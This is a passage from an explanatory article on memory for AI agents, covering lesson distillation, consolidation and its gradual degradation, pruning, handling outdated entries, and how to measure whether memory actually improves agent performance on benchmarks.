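In each round, the model attempts questions that require web research, and a language model writes lessons from the attempts. A copy of the model with these lessons in its context window acts as the teacher. The student, which is the model without the lessons, learns to imitate the teacher and then starts the next round. The table shows success rates on WebWalkerQA, a web research benchmark, for Qwen3-4B, which scored 16.6% before training.

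| Lessons | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Qwen, all shown at once | 21.0% | 18.7% | 8.5% |
| Written by Qwen, selected at each step | 29.0% | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| Written by DeepSeek-V4, all shown at once | 25.9% | 31.0% | 12.8% |
| Written by DeepSeek-V4, selected at each step | 30.6% | 30.7% | 33.1% |

When the teacher saw all the lessons at once, the model improved at first, but by the third round it was worse than before any training. Third-round models trained this way answered without using any tool in 63.8% of cases, whereas those trained with lessons selected at each step never did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the teacher saw advice about finishing when it should still have been searching, and passed on the tendency to stop early.

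The training also damaged the model's ability to use written memory. After two rounds, the model in the first row scored 18.7% without lessons in its context window and 9.0% with them. This same model, given lessons to read, is the teacher for the next round, so each round of training can make the next one worse.

Chen and colleagues recommend three remedies: use general principles instead of details from single episodes, select them for each step, and train on the teacher's complete successful attempts instead of its corrections to the student's attempts. Selecting lessons at each step seems especially important, because every run that did so stayed well above the untrained model on WebWalkerQA, with either kind of training. The experiments used only two small models and three rounds, so they do not show whether the remedies would keep working over months of use. A bad lesson is also easier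 to remove from a store outside the model, where a developer can find and delete it, than from the weights, where it has no separate entry.

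## Revising, merging and deleting memories

A memory store that only grows becomes harder to use, and its entries go out of date. Most of the lessons that Jayaram and colleagues collected were near-duplicates. When a search returns the five closest entries, copies of one lesson can fill all five places and keep out anything else the agent needs. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an older Claude model filled 413 files with notes while playing a Pokémon game, and spent more and more of its time looking through them.

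Most systems use a language model to merge, correct and delete memories. Researchers call this consolidation when it turns many memories into fewer or more general ones. Each rewrite can drop details, and the next rewrite starts from what is left. If each rewrite has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, the chance that the detail survives 20 rewrites is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The model can also introduce mistakes, which later rewrites then build on.

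### One document or many small items

The simplest design keeps everything in one document. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) has a model write a page of advice to itself while it works through a series of problems. After each problem, the model reads the page, the problem and its own answer, then rewrites the whole page. The method needs no answer key. In the Game of 24, where a player must combine four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 10% to 99% after it stored a short Python program that tries the combinations.

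*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), which introduced the ACE system, includes an example of this design failing. A model kept one document of advice for an agent working on AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. At step 60 the document had 18,282 tokens, and the agent scored 66.7%. At the next step the model rewrote it in 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no document. The paper calls this "context collapse". A model that has to reproduce a long text in full may summarise it instead, and this design keeps no copy of the old version.

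ACE avoids the problem because no model has to rewrite the whole memory. The memory is a list of separate items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. After an attempt, one model call extracts lessons from it and another proposes a few items to add or change. Ordinary software then applies these changes, so every other item stays unchanged. The software also removes items that nearly duplicate the meaning of another.

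Small updates protect what is already in the store, but they don't ensure that new lessons are correct. On AppWorld, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without memory, 51.9% with Dynamic Cheatsheet and 59.5% with ACE. Both methods learned during the test without being given correct answers, but AppWorld still provides good feedback because the agent's code either runs or fails. On two financial benchmarks with no such feedback, Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered the average from 69.1% to 65.4%. ACE raised it to 72.9%, but did worse than no memory on one of the two.

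Jayaram and colleagues ran ACE themselves and got a similar benefit. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate on AppWorld tasks rose from 72.0% to 80.4%, close to the gain from their own system. However, ACE puts its whole list into the context window, and the agent used 634,000 tokens per task, compared with 221,000 without ACE.

### A stream of puzzles with known answers

ACE prevents a single disastrous rewrite, but many small changes could still make a memory store worse. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for this gradual damage. To rule out bad experience as the cause of bad memories, they built ARC-AGI Stream, a test in which they could supply correct solutions.

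Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Software generates the puzzles from known types, so the researchers can tell when a model combines lessons from unrelated puzzles.

The agent's memory has two parts, a buffer of raw episodes (puzzles with their solutions) and a store of written lessons. At each step the model receives new episodes. It can retain an episode, delete an entry, or consolidate episodes into lessons. The researchers compared three set-ups:

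- **Force.** The model must consolidate at every step, and no raw episode survives to the next one.
- **Auto.** The model chooses among the three actions.
- **Episodic management only.** The model can retain and delete episodes but cannot write lessons.

In some tests the solutions come from the answer key. In others the agent learns from its own attempts.

For the study's best-known result, GPT-5.4 revisited 19 puzzles it had solved without memory. It received them one at a time, with the correct solutions, and updated its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, its accuracy on these puzzles had fallen from 100% to about 54%. When it instead wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles in a single update, its accuracy stayed at 100%.

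The starting figure of 100% probably makes the damage look larger than it was, because the original 19 puzzles may include some that GPT-5.4 happened to get right, and a few of those would fail on a second try whatever the memory contained. A wider set of 33 puzzles, which the model could solve without memory but not reliably, gives a fairer comparison. Over ten runs, its average accuracy on these was 58.5% (about 19 puzzles per run) without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. Runs typically differed from the average by about five points, so a fall of 20 points is well beyond chance.

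### One update or many

Other benchmarks showed the same difference between one update and many. On ALFWorld, which simulates household chores, lessons that a model updated batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than lessons it wrote in one pass over the same trajectories. Results were better, and memory deteriorated more slowly, when the model consolidated each type of task separately instead of mixing several types in a batch.

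Memory often helped at first. On ScienceWorld, with four trajectories per update, scores peaked around step 20 and then declined through step 100, sometimes falling below the score without memory. On the simulated shop WebShop, an agent with Agent Workflow Memory succeeded 64% of the time after learning from eight examples, but only 20% after 128, the same as without memory. A developer who tested such a system only after its first few updates would conclude that it worked well.

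Starting with good lessons did not prevent the decline. GPT-5.4 wrote an initial set for ALFWorld, and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then kept updating it from the same trajectories. Three models that used the lessons all did worse as the updates continued. The switch to a weaker writer may partly explain the decline. Even so, the result suggests that having a cheaper model maintain an expensive model's notes to save money can make the notes less useful.

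A deployed agent cannot learn everything in one pass, because its experience arrives over months. But if it keeps its old transcripts, it can occasionally discard its lessons and rewrite them from all the transcripts. This takes more compute as the transcripts accumulate, and eventually they will not fit in one context window.

Capable models also had problems when they had full control of their memory. Zhang and colleagues ran four models as general-purpose coding agents, with reasoning set to the maximum, and let them inspect, revise and delete their notes freely. The table shows their accuracy on ARC-AGI Stream.

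| Accuracy (%) | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Two of the models ended below their no-memory score, one matched it, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept nearly half of its gain. Each peak is the best of several noisy scores, so some fall from it was likely even if the memory had stayed equally good. The test used 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's rise to 80% was a gain of one puzzle. It later fell to ten points below its no-memory score, which is five fewer puzzles solved.

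### Comparing lessons with the episodes behind them

If consolidation is worth doing, lessons should beat the raw episodes from which the model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by putting either the full trajectories or the lessons into the context window. These are the success rates on ALFWorld:

| Success rate (%) | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5 Mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54 | 52 | 79 |
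| All raw trajectories | 90 | 81 | 92 |
| ACE, given correct answers | 85 | 56 | 83 |
| ACE | 79 | 60 | 73 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 65 | 48 | 81 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 58 | 50 | 81 |

Raw trajectories scored highest in every column, and some kinds of lessons did worse than no memory. Results on AppWorld were more mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE, 66% with raw trajectories and 68% without memory. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76% with the version of ACE that had correct answers and 73% with raw trajectories. In ExpeL's earlier tests on ALFWorld, whole episodes scored higher than lessons.

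These scores also don't account for how many tokens raw episodes use, since every memory went into the context window in full. The study concludes that keeping episodes cannot be a permanent solution, because the history grows without limit.

On ARC-AGI Stream, models in the Auto set-up chose to fill the buffer with raw episodes and wrote few lessons. When the researchers kept only the lessons, accuracy fell to the no-memory level. The set-up that could not write lessons matched or outperformed Auto.

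### What in an update causes the harm

During a streamed update, the model may lose information when it first turns an episode into a lesson, let flawed earlier lessons influence how it reads a new episode, or damage old lessons by editing them. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by giving GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order, one per update, while restricting what it could see or change.

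| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| See and rewrite all existing lessons | 43.2 |
| See existing lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0 |
| Only add new lessons, without seeing existing ones | 70.0 |
| Keep raw trajectories and write no lessons | 76.6 |

In the paper's experiments, forbidding the model to rewrite its old lessons while it could still see them raised accuracy by only 6.8 points. Hiding them raised it by another 20. The larger problem therefore seems to be that the model interprets each new episode in light of its existing lessons, so an early mistake shapes what it learns later. The paper concludes instead that rewriting in place is the most damaging part of an update, but its figures fit the first explanation at least as well. Allowing deletion added 14 points to the version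 that could see its lessons but only add to them. The last 6.6 points, between hidden lessons and raw trajectories, are the accuracy lost by turning trajectories into lessons at all.

The faulty lessons had three recurring problems. One was that the model combined episodes that did not belong together. Given time, the model could tell the puzzle types apart. In the Auto set-up, it kept examples of all six types after 71 steps and 568 examples. But when it had to write lessons from each batch of eight new examples, it often merged different types into one lesson.

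Lessons also lost the conditions under which they applied. In ALFWorld, some tasks require the agent to put an object somewhere, and others require it to clean the object first. Lessons from one kind of task came to read as advice for both, and misled the agent. The same effect appeared in a sequence of 15 ScienceWorld tasks. The agent did much worse with a store that combined all the tasks so far than with one written afresh for each task. The combined store also gathered overgeneral lessons about five times as fast, according to a language model's grading of the entries.

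The remaining fault arose when the model's experience was too narrow. After repeatedly consolidating puzzles of a single type, the model still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. Its lessons described the examples it had seen rather than the method for solving them.

A single entry can cause much of the harm. In one WebShop memory, a workflow led the agent to keep clicking "Next" through pages of results instead of buying anything, and deleting that workflow raised the success rate. Input length alone did not explain the decline, since padding the input to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. Automatically improving the agent's instructions recovered part of the loss, but did so by telling the agent to distrust its memory.

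### Keeping the originals underneath

Consolidated lessons have also improved performance in some tests. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven memory systems, all using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. ACE raised success on ALFWorld from 78.4% to 97.8%, and progress on ScienceWorld from 66.9% to 91.9%. These results do not directly contradict the faulty-memories study, which used a different model, different tasks and a different number of updates. Together, the two studies suggest that repeated consolidation carries a serious risk of decline but does not always cause it.

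Zeng and colleagues propose Hippocam, a system that repeatedly consolidates an agent's history without deleting what it summarises. When the agent finishes a piece of work, a model replaces the messages about it with a short summary of the outcome and anything learned. As the history grows, the model summarises older summaries again, making them more abstract. Each summary keeps links to the messages it replaced, and these links form a tree. If the agent needs a detail that a summary omits, it can open the messages underneath, one level at a time.

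In the payments example, the top level might contain only the fact that the app returns long lists in pages. The next level would give the page size, 20 transactions, and the level below that would contain the original requests and replies.

Hippocam tied with ACE on ALFWorld but trailed it on ScienceWorld, where Hippocam scored 81.9%. It did better than ACE when the agent had to apply knowledge to a different kind of task. With a memory built from household tasks and then frozen, Hippocam averaged 78.9% on science tasks, while ACE, the next best system, averaged 62.7%. On a test of remembering details across many interleaved conversations, Hippocam scored 88.7% and the runner-up scored 50.4%. These results compare whole systems, so they do not isolate the benefit of keeping the originals. They do show that an agent can summarise its history many times and still do well if it can retrieve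 the details.

### Dreaming: checking notes against the record

An agent can judge a note better after a task than during it, when it does not yet know whether the note is right or what future tasks will need. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored memories, finds patterns and curates the memories. Dreaming runs between tasks, with the old transcripts available. In the faulty-memories study, by contrast, a model typically updated its lessons after every batch and often had no raw record to consult.

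Anthropic illustrates the value of the record with a session of *Pokémon Red* in which the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system, from west to east. Claude wrongly noted that a landmark, the Pokémon Center, was on the east side of the mountain. When it left the building, it therefore recorded that it had finished with Mt. Moon. A few steps later, it fell off a one-way ledge that drops the player back onto the earlier route. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude explained the fall in a way that fitted the false note.

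With this note in its memory, Claude fell back three times, retreated to an earlier city and never reached the next one. The researchers then ran a dreaming session on the same memory folder. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the error and corrected it. With the corrected note, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached the next city. This single case shows that dreaming can repair a false note, but not how often it does.

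Dreaming can correct a mistake only if the transcripts contain evidence against it. Here they did, because they recorded where Claude had actually walked. A transcript of the payments task that ended with the first total would contain no such evidence.

### Building a wiki

Dreaming can also produce something new, such as a wiki of linked pages that gather what the agent knows about each topic. Anthropic tried this on internal documents from Stainless, a software company it had acquired. There were about 350,000 files containing 420 million tokens, far too many to read for each question. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Claude Opus 5 explored the files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the sources. Each session continued from the last, and the agents coordinated through a shared log.

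The 25 test questions mentioned earlier were about these documents. Answers using search alone met 53% of the grading criteria, and the table gives the results with a wiki.

| Criteria met (%) | Wiki after 2 sessions | Wiki after 128 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki only | 13 | 48 |
| Wiki and search | 54 | 61 |

At first, adding the wiki to search barely helped, and even after 128 sessions the wiki could not replace searching the files. But using both worked better than using either alone, and took about 20,000 fewer tokens per question than search alone. Building the wiki took a lot of computing, so it reduces the total only if people ask enough questions.

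Many rounds of revision improved this memory, whereas repeated updates damaged the memories in the faulty-memories study. The most likely reason is that the agent still had the source documents, so it could check a page against them instead of relying on the previous version. The tasks also differ, since a wiki page records what the documents contain, while a lesson is a prediction about what will work in a new situation.

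A wiki helped most when answers were scattered across documents. Anthropic also tested it on files about company mergers, with 24 questions, more than half of which required information from several documents. Agents that consulted a wiki scored 87%, and those that only searched scored 73%. Consolidation can fail by removing too little as well as too much. In another legal task, ten documents totalling 115 KB became a wiki of 68 pages totalling 203 KB, which took longer to read than the documents.

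In a third legal task, several agents damaged the wiki they shared as memory. They had to prepare a briefing on a company acquisition from a set of contracts, and they all recorded the contract terms in a single table. They overwrote one another's entries, summarised terms poorly and left some out. A briefing based on this wiki covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders looked for (72%).

The instructions for building the wiki had not mentioned that contract terms mattered. The researchers had Claude reflect on the failures, revise the instructions and rebuild the wiki. In the new version, a single agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word. Coverage rose above 72%. The improvement may be smaller on new tasks, since the revised instructions came from failures on this one. However, the two main changes, giving each page one writer and quoting the text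 wherever the exact wording matters, are easy to apply elsewhere.

### Which entries deserve to stay

Pruning a store sensibly requires knowing which entries help. ExpeL has a model vote on each lesson, and ReMe deletes an entry if the agent fails too often after retrieving it. Jayaram and colleagues use a simpler measure, called support, which counts the lessons merged into each guideline. Their system merges lessons only when following one is equivalent to following the other. If the model omits a lesson when merging, the system keeps that lesson unchanged, so the support counts always add up to the original number of lessons.

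For DeepSeek-V3.2, this process turned 290 lessons into 191 guidelines, of which 144 had a support of one. It might seem safe to drop the 144, since each came from a single lesson. But the success rate on AppWorld kept rising as the researchers gave the agent more guidelines:

| Guidelines given to DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 79.8 |
| 12, from a prompt that asked for a short list | 82.7 |
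| 19 | 83.9 |
| 47 with a support of at least two | 85.7 |
| All 191 | 89.3 |

Adjacent rows differ by only a few tasks, which could be noise, but the first and last rows differ by 16. The 12 guidelines read well but gave less than a third of the full benefit. Much of the value was in advice about unusual situations, which a summary tends to leave out because each occurred only once.

A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, did better with a selection of its guidelines than with the full list. It completed 39.9% of tasks without memory, 51.2% with all 199 of its own guidelines, and 55.4% with about 29 chosen for each task. The selection always included the guidelines with a support of at least three, and added others whose original task resembled the current one. It increased the tokens used per task by 5%, compared with about 50% for the full list.

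The researchers' explanation is that the long list of special cases overwhelms a weak model. A guideline about one unusual situation helps only if the agent can tell when a task doesn't match that situation, and the agent must judge this for every guideline it reads. A search makes most of these judgements in advance. The gap between 51.2% and 55.4% is seven tasks, slightly above the five that the researchers treat as noise. They also chose the best settings using the test tasks, which slightly inflates the selected set's score.

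Ability alone does not predict how much a model will gain. Gemma-4-31B started at 63.4%, well ahead of gpt-oss-120b, but gained only about one point from its full set of guidelines. A developer therefore has to try several amounts of memory with their chosen model.

Support also doesn't measure whether a guideline is correct. The faulty rule about page lengths had high support, yet correcting it raised success on the hardest tasks from 66.7% to 73.0%. The counts are easy to lose, too. An early version of the product's merging step rebuilt each guideline's record from a fixed list of fields that did not include support, so it dropped the count without raising an error.

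### Adding up evidence across batches

A better measure of an entry's worth is how much it changes the results. *Marginal Advantage Accumulation for Memory-Driven Agent Self-Evolution* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for each proposed change to a memory, using batches of old transcripts because rerunning the agent to test every change would be expensive.

Results from a single batch of tasks can easily mislead. In one example, reviewers reject an agent's charts for lacking axis labels, so the system proposes adding labels at the end of all plotting code. This works for a batch of ordinary charts but causes errors in a later batch of heatmaps and 3D plots. A system that judged the proposal on the first batch alone would accept it permanently.

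The method asks a language model to estimate, from 0 to 100, how well the agent would do on a batch $B$ with the present memory $M$, and how well with the memory $M_i$ that includes change $i$. The difference is the change's marginal advantage:

$$\delta_i = u(M_i, B) - u(M, B)$$

The method uses the difference in scores because batches vary in difficulty, which makes raw scores incomparable. A good change might score 40 on a hard batch while a useless one scores 80 on an easy batch. Different batches can also lead to the same proposal in different words, so the method treats proposals as the same if they make the same type of change in the same place and their cosine similarity is at least 0.85.

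The system then keeps a running score for each proposal, using an exponential moving average, which gives recent evidence more weight. In its usual form, this is

$$A_t = \lambda A_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\,\delta_t$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and a starting score of zero, a proposal with an advantage of +10 in each of four batches scores 2.0 after the first batch and 5.9 after the fourth. If the axis-label proposal's advantage alternates between +20 and −20, it scores 4.0 after the first batch and −1.3 after the fourth. Accumulating evidence over four batches therefore reverses the ranking from the first batch.

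The method gave the best results in 14 of 16 combinations of benchmark and model, and used about 75% fewer tokens to optimise the memory. Its weakness is that a model estimates $u$ rather than measuring it. Yang and colleagues require only that the estimate have the right sign somewhat more often than chance, because random errors cancel over many batches. However, consistent errors, like those of the model judges discussed earlier, do not cancel.

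### When a correct entry becomes false

An entry can score well for months and then suddenly become wrong. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this reduces success by simulating a series of tasks in which the correct tool changes partway through. The agent is not told about the change and sees only whether each attempt succeeds. The table shows success rates while the old choice is wrong.

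| Success rate (%) | Simulated tools | Real file operations |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9 | 29.8 |
| Keep every entry | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Newest success replaces the old entry | 21.0 | 20.3 |
| Withdraw contradicted entries (TEPA) | 95.0 | 95.0 |

An agent that kept every entry did worse than one with no memory because it trusted outdated advice. Replacing old entries with newer successes did not help either, because the agent kept following the old entry and failing, so it never had a new success to store. An agent that wrongly learns to avoid a tool gets stuck in the same way.

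Zhou and colleagues give a simple condition for when memory does more harm than good. Let $\xi$ be the probability that the agent retrieves an outdated entry, $\eta$ the probability that it then follows the entry, and $b$ the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory is worse than none when

$$\xi \eta > b$$

If an agent retrieves an outdated entry in half of its tasks and follows it in 60% of those, its success rate falls by 30 percentage points. Its correct entries would have to raise the rate by the same amount to offset this.

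TEPA counts failures against an entry. Each entry has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is its current claim. For an entry with $s$ observations in its favour and $f$ against, the estimated reliability is $q = (s + 1)/(s + f + 2)$, the same formula that Tang and colleagues use for skills. The system withdraws the entry if $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This rule alone would be slow, because an entry with eight successes would need 21 failures before the system withdrew it. The system therefore also withdraws an entry when fewer than about a third of its recent results are successes. It archives withdrawn entries so that it can restore one if the old behaviour returns.

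The 95% success rate depends on favourable conditions. The agent was a fixed program, so the experiment tests the bookkeeping and not how a language model would react. The researchers also defined the keys in advance, which is easy for a tool setting but hard for a lesson such as "check the cart before paying". In a separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent read a series of facts, some of which replaced earlier ones. It answered 58.3% of questions correctly when the system kept everything and 89.0% with TEPA. Keeping only the latest version of each fact also gave 89.0%. Overwriting the old fact is enough when the new one is stated outright, and TEPA is useful only when the agent has to discover a change through failure.

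Some changes cause no visible failure. For example, the calendar service saved a meeting without any participants. The agent would have counted this as another success, which would have raised the outdated entry's recorded reliability.

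## Measuring whether memory makes an agent better

An agent with a memory store may score well only because its model was already good at the task. To find out what the memory added, a researcher has to run the same agent on the same tasks without it. A high recall score doesn't show that memory makes an agent better at its tasks. An agent could remember every page of transactions it has read and still stop at the first page next time. EverOS scored high on recall but was weak at software engineering.

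### Gain

Let $r_t^{M}$ be the agent's reward on task $t$ when it has its memory of earlier tasks, and $r_t^{0}$ the reward the same agent gets on the same task with an empty memory. The gain is the difference:

$$g_t = r_t^{M} - r_t^{0}$$

Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions about a payments app. Agent A runs on a strong model and agent B on a weaker one.

| | Correct without memory | Correct with memory | Gain | Normalised gain |
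|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 84 | 4 | 20% |
| Agent B | 40 | 64 | 24 | 40% |

Agent A ends 20 points ahead, but agent B has learned far more. The plain gain is a little unfair to agent A, which could have improved by 20 points at most. Normalised gain corrects for this by dividing the average gain by the room for improvement:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{M} - \bar{r}^{0}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{0}}$$

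Here $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. For agent A this gives 4/20, and for agent B 24/60.

A customer choosing between the two agents would still pick agent A, unless it cost much more to run. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the researcher Parth Asawa makes this point and recommends comparing reward, gain and cost side by side instead of combining them into one number.

The run without memory should match the run with memory in every other way. Memory systems often add instructions and extra model calls, which can change the results even if the stored content is useless. A useful second control is a run that replaces the stored content with meaningless filler, as in the tampering study.

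### Order, repetition and cost

If the later tasks are easier, scores will rise even for an agent that learns nothing. Gain removes this effect, because both runs face the same task at each point. But the order of the tasks also affects what the agent learns. If the agent's first question covers a year with 12 transactions, one page is enough, and it may store a tip to read only one page. If a year with 63 transactions comes first and the user objects to the total, it will probably store the opposite tip. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test with the tasks in several orders and average the results.

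Repeating the same tasks is also a problem, because the agent can do well by storing the answers. An agent that saved last week's total for the flatmates can repeat it without having learned to read every page. To test learning, the later tasks must be new but depend on something the earlier ones could have taught. A question about taxi rides would work, since the agent still has to read every page. Several of the results in earlier sections, including MUSE-Autoskill's, come from retrying the same tasks, so they are weaker evidence of learning than their size suggests.

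Memory also costs something to build. Let $C$ be the cost of collecting the experience and writing the entries, $c_0$ the cost of a task without memory, and $c_M$ the cost with it. If memory makes tasks cheaper, it pays for itself after $n$ tasks, where

$$n = \frac{C}{c_0 - c_M}$$

A memory that costs \$30 to build and cuts the cost of a task from 50 cents to 40 cents breaks even after 300 tasks. If memory makes tasks more expensive, as ACE did on AppWorld, it is worth using only when the results improve enough to justify the extra cost.

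### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to measure gain. It has 301 problems in six sequences, each from a different field. Every sequence has a hidden structure that the model can't have learned in training but can learn as it works through the problems.

| Field | Problems | What the agent can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Database querying | 40 questions | What the disguised table and column names mean |
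| Software engineering | 19 bug reports and requests | How the codebase is laid out |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones |
| Epidemiology | 20 studies | How studies with different definitions relate to one another |
| Poker | 120 hands | The opponent's exploitable habits |
| Sales forecasting | 12 forecasts | How sales grow at each furniture store |

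In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon product reviews. A column named `vrf` records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other groups. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers the price format doesn't need to use queries to check it again. Halfway through, the table names and some formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

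Two or three specialists reviewed each task to check that it was realistic and that an agent could learn from it. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times on each task, varying the order of the problems in some tasks.

They compared several ways of carrying experience forward. The simplest, full context, keeps the entire history of earlier problems in the context window. With a notepad, the model maintains its own notes, and software adds them to the next step. Mem0 and ACE work as described earlier. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and relies on compaction. The table shows seven of the 12 systems, with the cost of one run through all six tasks.

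| System | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost (\$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | 38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 31.5 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 18.3 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 14.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | 62.8 |

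Normalised reward compares every system with GPT-5.4's score without memory, while normalised gain compares each system with its own score without memory. The two figures are identical for GPT-5.4 with full context because both use the same baseline.

The paper concludes that full context outperforms dedicated memory systems. The figures support this for the notepad and ACE, which cost more than three times as much as full context with the same model. The evidence is weaker for Mem0, which matched full context's gain at the same cost. The margins of error were also wide, at about nine points for full context and six for Mem0. Mem0's lower reward suggests that its software made the model somewhat worse at the tasks before any learning.

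No system came close to the maximum. The top system, Sonnet 4.6 with full context, did most of its learning on three tasks. In sales forecasting, its reward had risen by the third forecast and stayed up. Its map of radio channels steadily improved. On the database task, memory mainly prevented failures, since the agent without memory often scored zero. The system gained almost nothing from experience in epidemiology, software engineering or poker. In epidemiology, agents appeared to follow chance correlations in the data.

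Asawa and colleagues also measured separately how well a system did on the first problem after the environment changed, when only older knowledge could help, and how much it gained afterwards from new feedback. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was best at applying old knowledge after a change, but slower to learn from new information. Full context and Claude Code adapted fastest. ACE carried over almost no old knowledge, as did GPT-5.4 with full context. A system's average gain may therefore not show whether it would suit a stable environment or a changing one.

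In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same 12 systems, none with a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. Sonnet 4.6 with full context still had the highest reward, but Claude Code had the same gain, 0.241. The leaderboard's figures differed somewhat from the paper's. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 now had a higher gain than full context (0.224 vs. 0.189) but a lower reward (0.148 vs. 0.189).

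The page also has figures for one task on which every system scores about 19.8 points without memory. With GPT-5.4, full context adds 26.4 points, Mem0 adds 14.0 and ACE adds 0.02. Because the starting points are the same, these differences come from how each system uses its experience.

Full context is a kind of memory in which the system stores whole episodes and retrieves all of them every time. This avoids storing the wrong information or failing to retrieve what is relevant. But the benchmark's sequences have at most 120 problems, far fewer than an agent would meet in months of work.

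### What newer models write down

Anthropic used the same database task to compare generations of Claude models. Only a directory of notes carried over from one question to the next. After answering each question, Claude learned the correct answer and could write a note for later questions.

机器之心 describes the ideal procedure as a loop: record a failure, suggest what caused it, test the suggestion, and turn the result into a rule. An agent that reported a price 100 times too high might suspect that the column is in cents, check this with a query, and store a rule to divide electronics prices by 100. The models got different distances through the loop:

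- Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggested causes but didn't test them. Its directory was a scatter of files containing unverified guesses.
- Claude Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked.
- Claude Sonnet 5 marked answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections when it was wrong.
- Claude Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop. Most of its entries included a rule, how it knew the rule was right, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about traps.
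- Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also completed it.

*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* gives the average rewards for the last three.

| | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

The two newest models have the highest rewards, but Opus 5 gained more from its memory. If 1 is the highest possible reward, Opus 5 has the largest normalised gain, at about 60% compared with 53% for the other two. The newer models started with higher rewards and finished with nearly the same reward. They may have reached a practical limit, since even an agent that remembers everything relevant needs at least one query to answer some questions.

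Instructions made a large difference, sometimes for the worse. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 used memory well when told only that they had a memory folder. When Anthropic added a rule to record only failures, both models lost most of the benefit of memory. This makes sense for a database, because much of what is worth remembering, such as the meaning of a column, comes from queries that worked. Successes also supplied most of the useful lessons in the ReasoningBank tests.

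Without being told to, the weaker Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten. When Anthropic told Sonnet 4.6 to read its memory first and to test its explanations for wrong answers, its score nearly doubled. A memory system may therefore score poorly only because the instructions left out something the model needed.

Models that are good at other work also aren't always good at writing memories. Letta's *evaluating memory in production agents* reports that GLM-5.2 did well on coding benchmarks but was among the weakest models at writing and following memories. Letta builds agents with memory, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this skill, but its finding fits the differences among the Claude models.

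### 413 files and one badge

Anthropic's other comparison used *Pokémon Red*, in which a player's badges mark progress. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus an index file, and had won four badges.

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These files kept going out of date as the game changed. At around step 10,000 it began its fourth "main" memory folder. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game.

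Fable 5 recorded only what the game would not show it again. The player's money and position are on the screen every turn, but the agent loses a plan unless it writes it down. The index file held current goals, plans for major battles and rules for using the memory, and the two folders held routes and strategies. Opus 5.5 kept a similarly small set of notes, revised them as it played, and finished the game.

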